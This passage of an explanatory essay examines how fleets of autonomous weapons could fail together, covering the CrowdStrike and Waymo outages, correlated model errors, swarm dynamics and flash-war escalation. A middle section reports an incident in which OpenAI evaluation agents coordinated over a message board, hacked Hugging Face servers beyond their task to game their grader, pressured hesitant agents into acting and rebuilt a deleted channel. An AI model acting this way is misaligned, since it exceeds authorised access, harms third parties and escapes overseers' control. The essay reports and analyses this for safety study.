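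Scharre's preferred safeguard, a person who approves each attack, has the same bottleneck. It works while requests arrive slowly, but a mass attack could produce hundreds in a minute. Cummings, whose study of self-driving crashes draws lessons for weapons, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An army that did the same would have to train these staff and keep them on standby for an emergency that might never happen.

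### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's failure was faster and much larger. The company's security software watches for intruders on customers' computers and regularly receives small files that describe new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows devices. The file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, so it reached more than 100,000 devices a minute on average.

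CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a definition, released that February, that listed 21 pieces of information to check when the program supplied only 20. The tests did not reveal the mismatch because they used a wildcard for the last item, which accepted any value, so the program never had to read it. The first files sent to customers also used a wildcard there. The file of 19 July required a particular value, so the program tried to read a 21st item, went past the end of its list in the computer's memory, and crashed Windows.

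CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not received it but did not repair the others. Somebody had to start each affected machine in safe mode and delete the file, GeekWire reported, and staff had to do this by hand unless their organisation could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Recovery took about ten days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97 percent of the company's Windows installations were back online on 24 July and about 99 percent on 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

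A faulty file of hand-written rules caused the CrowdStrike crash, not the learned models that the company's software also contains. A fleet can therefore suffer a common-mode failure without machine learning.

Both fleets failed by stopping, and neither attacked anyone. These failures are good evidence that a shared fault can affect many machines within hours and that people may take much longer to fix it, but they don't indicate how often a shared fault would make weapons fire.

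### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

An army could train several models separately and divide them among its weapons. This protects the fleet only if the models make different mistakes. Research on both ordinary programs and learned models suggests that separately developed versions often make the same ones.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment, in which students at two universities coded 27 versions of a program by hand from the same specification. The program decided whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile-defence problem. Each version went through a million tests. Most versions rarely failed, but they failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and on a few tests eight versions failed together.

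Learned models behave similarly. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the individual mistakes of image-recognition networks and people. Networks with very different designs tended to fail on the same pictures, but their mistakes overlapped with people's little more than expected by chance. This supports Scharre's case for a human check, since a person is more likely than another network to catch a network's mistakes.

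More recent work has looked mainly at language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

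Answering questions is very different from recognising a tank, so the 60 percent figure cannot be applied to weapons. But Shaya's radar experiments suggest a similar problem. Two networks with different earlier training learned from the same pictures, and both still relied on the background as a shortcut.

Variety works better when some of the machines don't have the faulty part. Computers running Linux or macOS weren't affected by the CrowdStrike failure because they don't use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. For weapons, that would probably mean different training pictures or sensors, not just different network designs.

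### What the remedies would cost in combat

Suppose the army splits its 1,000 drones into four groups of 250 and gives each group its own model. Each model has its own weakness, which a different rare condition exposes on one mission in 500. A failure then usually causes about 125 wrongful attacks instead of 500, but failures happen on about one mission in 125 instead of one in 500. The average is still one wrongful attack per mission. An army would probably accept this trade, because a disaster a quarter of the size is easier to survive and to stop. But the army gains nothing from the split if all four models fail in the same condition, such as snow.

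The army would also have to test four models. With about two days of trials for each, this would take more than eight days, too long for weekly updates. Operators would have to remember which drones they could trust in which conditions. In a fast-moving campaign, some units would end up with the model least suited to the terrain.

Another option is to put two models on each drone and let it attack only if both recognise a target. If each errs once in 1,000 encounters and their errors are unrelated, they err together once in a million. But if the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, they err together once in 2,000, which only halves the risk. The drone would also miss every real target that either model failed to recognise, and it would need more computing power.

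Staged release limits how many machines a faulty update reaches. Engineers send the update to a few machines and watch them, then send it to larger groups or withdraw it if something goes wrong. CrowdStrike did not stage releases of the type of file that contained the fault, but began doing so afterwards. Staged release would very likely have kept the damage small, because the faulty file crashed computers almost as soon as they used it.

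A rare condition is harder to catch with a staged release. If an army gives a new model to 50 drones for five missions, the snow in the worked example has only a 1 percent chance of falling in that time. Waymo's checks had in effect gone through a staged release, but the problem didn't show in the early stages because a few dozen cars would never have overwhelmed the assistants.

Waiting also gets people killed if the old model can't recognise the enemy's new camouflage or keeps attacking the wrong vehicles. CrowdStrike had sent these files out quickly for a similar reason, to keep up with new methods of attack. An army under fire would be tempted to skip the stages, especially when the update seemed urgent.

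The remaining remedy is for each weapon to hold its fire whenever its model has low confidence. This works well for a drone that can circle or fly home, but it does not prevent errors the model makes with high confidence. Some weapons also cannot stop safely, such as a ship's gun, which lets an incoming missile through if it pauses. If the whole fleet stops firing at once because of low confidence, the army loses its defence along its entire front, which is also a common-mode failure. An enemy who discovered what lowers the model's confidence could cause this failure on purpose.

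A stop order can also cover only the conditions in which the fault appears. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). An army could likewise forbid its drones to attack in snow and let them keep fighting elsewhere, if someone had worked out that snow was the cause.

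A fleet-wide alarm could work even if no one had identified the cause of the fault. Waymo has added alerts for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic signals, and an army could pause its drones automatically when they begin attacking far more often than usual. In the snow example, 500 attacks in an hour would stand out at once. But the start of a real enemy offensive would also cause a jump in attacks, and a pause would do the most damage then. The officer on duty might have only minutes to decide whether the drones were malfunctioning or responding to an offensive.

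## How weapons in a swarm could lead one another astray

The drones in the snow made the same mistake without exchanging a message. Radio links add another danger because one drone's mistake can cause the next drone's, and drones that mislead one another this way would be acting together.

Researchers call a group's behaviour emergent when it results from interactions among the members and nobody specified it for any one of them. Emergent behaviour can be harmless, useful or dangerous, and it doesn't require learning.

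### Flocks and a broken compass

Three simple rules are enough to make a flock, and computer animators have used them since the 1980s. Each member keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, turns towards their average direction, and moves towards their average position. A drone that followed these rules would keep updating its velocity v:

v(new) = v + a·S + b·(V − v) + c·(X − x)

Here S points away from neighbours that are too close, V and X are the neighbours' average velocity and position, x is the drone's own position, and a, b and c set how strongly each rule counts. A group of drones that follows this formula will move together, part around an obstacle and close up again behind it, even though no term in the formula describes a flock.

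The rule about direction can also spread a fault. Suppose ten drones are meant to fly north and can all hear one another. One has a broken compass and flies steadily east, 90 degrees off course. At each step, the other nine take the average of all ten headings as their new heading. They are 9 degrees off course after one step, 17 after two, and about 47 after seven. The gap between their heading and the faulty drone's shrinks by a tenth each time, so eventually all ten fly east. The nine follow the faulty drone, though nobody told them to, because it never changes its own heading.

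The nine do much better if each also keeps to its own planned route. If the plan counts for half and the average for half, they settle about 8 degrees off course. (All these numbers are invented.)

Freezing a weapon's model doesn't rule out new group behaviour in the middle of a mission, because these drones can go astray together without learning anything or changing their software. Testing each drone alone would reveal one faulty compass but not its effect on the other nine drones.

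### Hide-and-seek

Group behaviour is harder to foresee when the members have learned how to act. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects, and lock objects so that only their own team could unlock them. The hiders had the first 40 percent of each game to prepare while the seekers stood still.

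After the preparation time, hiders earned a reward of 1 point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers scored the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area, but none earned points for touching a box or a ramp.

Six strategies appeared, each in response to the one before. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the walls. The hiders needed only another 10 million games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there.

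The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were taking a box to one of the locked ramps, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

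The agents also learned to work as a team. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for the same shelter. When defending against box-riding, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. The agents couldn't send each other messages. They all ran the same model, but each acted only on what it could observe and remember.

Riding the boxes depended on a quirk of the simulator, so a real robot that tried it would probably just stand on a box. A swarm trained in simulation could likewise learn a tactic that fails or has a different effect in real flight. But the box-riding tactic appeared during training, so the researchers could see it before anyone used the agents. They warned that watching for new behaviour would become unworkable as simulated worlds grew more complex.

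Unscripted tactics can carry over from simulation to real aircraft. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two simulated drones to race each other, then used the learned controls to fly real drones weighing 32 grams. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its rival and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for violent manoeuvres. The drones learned to overtake and to block each other, although neither tactic earned points directly. They flew indoors, where 25 cameras tracked both aircraft and supplied their positions, which is much better information than drones would have in battle.

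Research on defence against swarms is closer to military use. In *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned model steers simulated defenders that surround an attacking swarm and herd it to a safe area. The defenders coped with attack patterns they had not been trained on. When the attackers flew in a wide V, for example, the defenders spread out to encircle them. But when two groups of attackers came from different directions, the researchers, not the model, divided the defenders into two groups. The model then arranged each group. The defenders' behaviour in these tests was flexible, and it was what the designers wanted. An armed swarm that surprised its own testers would be stronger evidence for the fears about emergent behaviour, but armies have little reason to publicise such a test.

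### Klare's warning

Michael Klare, a professor emeritus of peace and world-security studies, argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried* (2024) that communicating weapons could go much further. He accepted that most autonomous weapons then in development in the United States would work alongside crewed aircraft and vehicles, under human command. But he worried about an alternative that Scharre championed in 2014, in which the members of a swarm share what they see and "vote" on how to attack.

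Commanders would give such a swarm an objective, such as destroying every radar in an area, and leave it to choose the method. Klare expected the weapons to settle on tactics that nobody had programmed. These might include destroying civilian infrastructure, or communications that nuclear forces also use. He also wondered whether the "group-mind" could override a failsafe that sends drones home when they lose contact, or even fire on its own side.

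The experiments support the first step of this argument well, because agents given an objective and no instructions found tactics that surprised the people who built them. But Klare imagined a swarm choosing new tactics "while in motion", whereas box-riding took hundreds of millions of games to develop. A frozen swarm would bring most of its tactics from training. New ones could still arise in battle when drones interact in conditions that nobody tested, as with the broken compass, but a swarm could not go through six rounds of strategy during one flight.

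A swarm might also plausibly attack the wrong kind of target, but only if its designers let the learned model choose targets. If the swarm earned points for each radar that went silent and lost none for harming civilians, it might learn to attack the power station that supplies all the radars.

Klare's suggestion about the failsafe is much less well supported. If the order to fly home is a hand-written rule in the drone's flight computer, separate from the learned model, the other drones' votes can't change it. If the learned model decides when to go home, training could weaken that behaviour, because a drone that stays longer can earn more points. The hide-and-seek agents had no failsafe, so their games provide no evidence either way.

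The experiments give no evidence that a swarm would turn on its own side. Hiders won and lost points as a team, so they never had a reason to betray one another. A swarm might fire on friendly troops because it mistook them for the enemy, but that would not mean it had changed sides.

Klare refers to "limited test data" on unconventional tactics without naming a test. He also quotes a 2021 warning from an American commission on AI about "untested complexities of interaction" between weapons, and takes it to mean emergent behaviour. But the phrase could at least as well describe opposing armies' machines reacting to each other. Within a single swarm, the more likely danger is that one drone makes a mistake and the others treat it as correct, rather than that the drones form a group mind.

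### How far a false report travels

Suppose a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and radios the tractor's position. Some of the drones that receive the report accept it and pass it on as if they had seen the tank themselves. Let R be the average number of drones that each misled drone misleads. If ten drones receive each report and each drone has an 8 percent chance of accepting it, R is 0.8.

With R below 1, the report stays local. The first drone misleads 0.8 others on average, those mislead 0.64 more, and so on, so the expected number of misled drones is

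1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

This is an average. If each drone accepts or rejects the report independently, about 45 percent of false reports mislead no drones beyond the first, while a few mislead dozens.

With R above 1, a report can spread through the whole swarm. Take R = 1.5 and assume that the swarm is well mixed, meaning that every drone is equally likely to hear every other. Let z be the share of drones that end up misled. The average drone then receives 1.5z convincing reports, and the chance that a particular drone receives none is about e^(−1.5z). The drones that receive none are the ones that are not misled, so

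1 − z = e^(−1.5z)

The solution is z ≈ 0.58. In a swarm of 1,000, a chain that takes off misleads about 580 drones. Not every chain takes off, because the first few drones may mislead no others. The chance that a chain takes off is also about 58 percent, since it satisfies the same equation.

A change that looks harmless can turn a swarm in which mistakes die out into one in which they spread. Suppose testers measure R = 0.8 in a swarm and find that mistakes die out quickly. The army then flies twice as many drones in the same airspace, with the same model and the same radio. Each report now reaches twenty drones instead of ten, R rises to 1.6, and a single mistake can mislead almost two-thirds of the swarm.

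A chain of mistakes can also spread faster than an operator can stop it. With R = 1.5, one mistake misleads on average more than 100 drones within nine rounds of messages. If a round takes five seconds, an operator has about 45 seconds to notice the first wrong report and stop the rest.

R falls if each drone checks the object with its own sensors before accepting a report. If these checks reject half of the false reports, R falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the average chain is four drones long. The checks have to reject at least a third of the false reports to bring R down to 1. Drones running the same model may reject far fewer, because they make the same mistakes.

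Broken links have a similar effect. If jamming cuts half of the links at random, R again falls to 0.75.

| Swarm | R | Result of one false report |
|---|---|---|
| No checks, all links working | 1.5 | May mislead about 58% of the swarm |
| Own look rejects a tenth of false reports | 1.35 | May mislead about 47% of the swarm |
| Own look rejects half of false reports | 0.75 | Misleads 4 drones on average |
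| Half the links broken | 0.75 | Misleads 4 drones on average |
| Own look rejects half, half the links broken | 0.375 | Misleads 1.6 drones on average |

But jamming is a poor safeguard, since it blocks corrections and orders to stop as well as false reports. It would be better to divide the swarm into groups that don't pass targets to one another. With ten groups of 100 drones and R = 1.5 within each group, one false report would mislead about 58 drones at worst, instead of about 580 in an undivided swarm. However, correct reports wouldn't spread beyond a single group either.

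Voting can keep one drone's mistake from spreading. Suppose a single report is enough to convince a drone, and each misled drone convinces four others on average. A chain of false reports that doesn't die out early then misleads 98 percent of the swarm. If a drone instead needs reports from two others before it believes them, one mistaken drone misleads nobody.

This protection fails when enough drones make the same mistake independently. In a well-mixed swarm of 1,000 with the two-report rule, 20 mistaken drones bring the total number mistaken to only about 24. But 100 bring it to about 880, because many drones then hear from two mistaken ones. The tipping point is about 41 drones, and snow that fools a tenth of the swarm at once would mislead well over that number.

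Voting also fails if drones repeat reports without recording which drone first saw the object. One sighting can then reach a drone by two routes and count as two votes. Engineers can prevent this by attaching the identity of the original observer to every report.

Drones in a real swarm mostly receive reports from their neighbours, which mostly receive reports from each other. Many reports therefore go to drones that already have them, and a chain usually spreads more slowly than the formulas for a well-mixed swarm predict. But if every drone reads a shared map of targets, one false entry reaches the whole swarm at once.

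An attack that spread like this could pass three of the four tests for an uprising, because many weapons would be acting together against their operators' intent. It would also pass the fourth if an order to stop did not reach the weapons or did not work.

### The Hugging Face incident

Software agents have already acted together without permission on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent was a language model carrying out a long task on a computer by itself. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

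*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who wrote it, spent six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents and asked them for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

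The agents seem to have wanted to pass their test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work, and hoped Hugging Face's systems would reveal how that program worked. Wijk and colleagues had the records of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack sorted by motive. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the marking program, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

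Much of the effort rested on the agents' false belief that the marking program would check how they had obtained their answers as well as the answers themselves. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". The belief came from a published description of the test, which some agents had read and then repeated on the message board, so it spread partly from a shared source and partly from agent to agent.

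One agent predicted from very little data that many of the agents' virtual computers were about to reset, but other agents quickly showed that it was wrong. Another made a similar mistake and persuaded others to hurry their plans before a wave of resets that did not come.

Agents also persuaded one another to act despite their doubts. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent hesitated because it judged that the next step would do unauthorised harm. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, and went ahead when none replied. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn from the experiment.

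About 20 percent of the agents on the board were involved in the attack until one demonstrated a way to read Hugging Face's files. The share then rose very quickly to above 90 percent. This resembled the shared map more than a chain of neighbours, because every agent could read the same board. A few agents still refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from copying private data. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, the idea was rejected as social engineering.

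The swarm was also fairly disorganised. Agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one set off an unwanted reaction by mistakenly posting under another's name. No single agent led, although one sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

The figures on motives are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The investigators found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, but the investigators write that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

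The incident passes the same three tests as the drone chain. Many agents acted together, and OpenAI had not intended the attack. It is weaker evidence on the fourth test, because nobody was trying to stop the agents for most of the time. A large group of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once early on 12 July, probably because of an outside process that investigators could not identify. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then spent several more days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, until an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

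Agents had built a first message board in May, and staff had noticed some of this activity. OpenAI erased that board in early July while repairing the service the agents had misused, and agents built a new one within days of the repair. OpenAI had not erased the board to break up the group, so the agents were not defying an order when they built another. But the episode shows that removing one channel is a weak remedy if agents still have a reason to communicate and can find another.

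### Why drones are a different case

The agents in July could write whatever they liked to one another, and they used this freedom to explain plans, recruit helpers and invent rules for working together. A typical drone could report only a position and a target type in a fixed format. It could pass on a false target, but it could not propose a new campaign.

The agents also had much more time. Many ran for days without needing fuel or ammunition, while a small drone would have landed or crashed long before the end of their first evening on the message board. The seven-hundredth agent could hack a distant company as easily as the first, but every drone in an attack has to fly to its target and usually destroys itself on arrival.

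The setting was unusual as well. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI had never seen any of its models solve, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI later found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI made this comparison, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

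Some of what happened could still recur in a swarm. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, and they attacked Hugging Face, which it had not authorised as a target. Similarly, in an unintended engagement, a weapon does what it was built to do, but to someone it was not sent to attack.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which models had learned to work in teams. Engineers would deliberately train the members of a swarm to cooperate, so they would also have to teach them when not to. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. An equivalent rule for a swarm would let a drone treat another drone's message as a reason to look at a target, but never as permission to attack it.

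After the mix-up over names, some agents began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent them. Military radios can do the same, which would keep an enemy from posing as a member of the swarm. But a signature only proves which drone sent a report. If that drone mistook a tractor for a tank, the others would receive a false report with a valid signature.

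The comparison would become much closer if an army let language-model agents plan a swarm's missions. Those agents could exchange plans in ordinary sentences, and if one hesitated, another could tell it to go ahead. They could also keep working between flights, while people recharged and rearmed the drones. OpenAI says its monitoring software, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An army could monitor planning agents at a base in the same way, but would have to do so before launch, because jamming might cut off the drones in flight.

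## When opposing fleets react to each other

Drones on opposite sides of a war can trigger reactions in each other without exchanging messages. Scharre and others fear a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another so quickly that fighting starts or spreads before people can intervene. Testing offers limited protection, because an army can't try its weapons against the enemy's real software until the two sides' systems meet.

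### From one shot to two thousand

Suppose two armies, each with 1,000 armed drones, face each other across a border, and neither government wants a war. A gust of wind turns an eastern scout drone towards the west. A western drone classifies the turn as an attack and fires. The eastern drones detect the shot and fire two back, following a written rule to return two shots for every one fired at them. The western drones have the same rule and fire four. By then, officers on both sides are still trying to find out what happened to the scout.

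If each response takes three seconds, each drone carries one shot, and every drone survives long enough to fire, both fleets run out of ammunition after 33 seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire at a single aircraft.

Whether the firing grows depends on both armies' rules. If the western drones answer each shot with *a* shots and the eastern drones answer each with *b*, one round of replies from both sides multiplies the firing by *a* × *b*, which here is 2 × 2 = 4. As with false reports in a swarm, the firing spreads if this product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The product can exceed 1 even if neither army writes a rule as reckless as two shots for one, because several drones may answer the same shot. If five drones see a shot and each fires back once, the fleet has answered one shot with five.

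### The crash of 6 May 2010

People who warn of a flash war usually compare it to the "flash crash" in American financial markets. According to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, share prices had already fallen by more than 4 percent that day when, at 2:32 pm, a mutual fund firm started a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of E-Minis, which are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The sale set off other trading programs, some of which buy and sell far faster than a person can.

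FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that fast traders passed 27,000 contracts among themselves and that by 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000. Investors selling for longer-term reasons, including the fund, had sold about 80,000 in all, while those buying for longer-term reasons had bought only about 50,000. The main share indices fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the SEC and CFTC, the two regulators that investigated. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses before the recovery at about $1 trillion.

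At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the official findings quoted by Drum (2010). CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, explained that the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 as prices rose, so the pause seems to have stopped the loop even though the sale that started it continued.

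The pause covered only one product, and at about 2:45 buyers were also disappearing from the market for individual shares. Regulators later introduced trading pauses for individual shares too. An official committee judged that the five-second halt had worked but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The crash shows that programs owned by competing firms can drive one another to a result that none of the firms wanted. It is weaker evidence about how a war would start, because a real and very large sale triggered the crash, not a misread signal. Deaths in a border fight would also be permanent, whereas prices can recover in minutes.

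### A halt between enemies

Every E-Mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at the same instant, so stopping put none of them at a disadvantage. Enemies at war have no shared institution that could pause both sides at once. "There's no rough way to call timeout," Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast. He liked the idea of a speed limit on warfare but did not know how anyone would impose one.

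An army can still slow the loop without the enemy's agreement. Suppose the eastern army has its drones answer only two shots in five, which lowers b to 0.4. With a still at 2, the product is 0.8, and the firing stops after about seven shots on average, five from the west and two from the east. The eastern army could also require an officer to approve every answer. If it then takes a minute to respond, a full round lasts 63 seconds instead of six, because the western drones fire only in response to shots.

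With either brake, the eastern army takes more fire than it returns. Both are also much less effective if the western drones attack without waiting for return fire. If the first shot began a real invasion, an army with such a brake might lose its forward positions before an officer released the brake.

Governments have given the problem little attention. The American commission on AI that Klare quoted warned of "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability", but its 756-page report had only four pages on modest steps to reduce the danger, according to the Arms Control Association.

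### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, explored such a conflict in a wargame and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players represented China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, in a future East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. The players could choose how much autonomy to give these systems, and they used that choice to signal resolve.

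The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published a turn-by-turn account. The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.

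In the game, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some uncrewed ones. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

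RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In Sasakawa's account, misunderstanding contributed at least as much. China could regard the attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk because nobody died, but the allied players responded by sinking a submarine, killing its crew. They chose to do so, so this was not a case of machines escalating within half a minute, before people could intervene. The automatic missile defences provoked no response, although they most resembled the systems that might drive a flash war.

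RAND judged escalation least likely when people made the decisions and machines were in danger, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in danger. The allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the allies' caution left China to decide when to escalate, much as the eastern army took more fire than it returned because of its brake.

RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation, which could make a loop harder to end. If one fleet pulled back from the border to stop the fighting, the other fleet's software might classify the move as preparation for another attack.

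RAND called the work exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios. Different players might have ended the crisis at the blockade, so the game shows one way such a conflict could grow but provides little evidence of how likely that is.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run far more games if language models replace human players. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues gave five models control of invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 preset actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models tended to escalate suddenly and unpredictably. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

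In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. It told that model the change was an accident but showed its opponent only the attack, much as the eastern army in the border example sees only that someone has fired.

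Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the simulated accidents, though it had already ordered a drastic step each time. No model made a concession, even when losing.

Time pressure may have made GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

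The results depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models write their own moves and set their own goals in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and they can't tell whether the lack of an assigned goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's games.

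A much larger test found more restraint but also inconsistency. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use more than 1.9 percent of the time. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. Each question stood alone, with no opponent to react, so the figures measure which options models tend to choose, not how two sides would react to each other.

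The scenario closest to a flash war comes from *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which an AI weapon set to fire automatically misfires and kills Chinese personnel. The paper compares the reactions of 107 national security experts with those of players simulated by language models. It reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

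In these games, a language model playing a leader reads about a crisis and writes out its reasons for the next move. A drone that scores pictures and follows a written rule can't bluff and has no representation of a crisis to escalate, so these percentages don't indicate how often opposing drones would start a fight. They matter if commanders use language models for advice in a crisis, or let them set the rules under which a fleet returns fire.

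### Would people keep the decision?

Governments can avoid a flash war by refusing to let machines open fire without a person's approval. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises don't cover drones. Senior American officers often talk of keeping people "in the loop", but Scharre points out that this isn't official US policy.

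He illustrates the value of a human decision with the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983, a new warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov doubted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. A written rule could also have required radar confirmation, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Petrov had minutes to decide, while the entire fight in the border example takes half a minute.

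Competition could weaken even a sincere commitment to wait before responding. If one army's drones respond in three seconds and the other's wait a minute, the slower side has a reason to drop the wait. The pressure is weaker for an army that can still fight after the first losses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons, where the effect of AI depends fundamentally on whether a state could still retaliate after an attack.

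One fair objection is that automated defences have faced each other since at least the 1980s without starting a war. That evidence is limited, because Scharre says armed forces have seldom used these systems in automatic mode in conflicts. Most of them also shoot at the incoming missile, not at the ship that launched it, so a successful interception gives the enemy nothing new to respond to. Their record is therefore weak evidence about armed drones that hunt whatever fired at them. It does suggest that an army could automate its defences while keeping people in charge of attacks, as long as the defences don't shoot down a crewed aircraft by mistake.

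### The flash war against the four tests

A flash war involves many weapons, so it passes the first test. It also passes the test of acting together in the literal sense, because each shot prompts others, though the weapons reacting to each other are on opposing sides.

The border example differs from an uprising in intent. Neither government wanted a war, but both had ordered their drones to return fire, and the drones followed those orders. Only the first shot, at the scout, was clearly a mistake.

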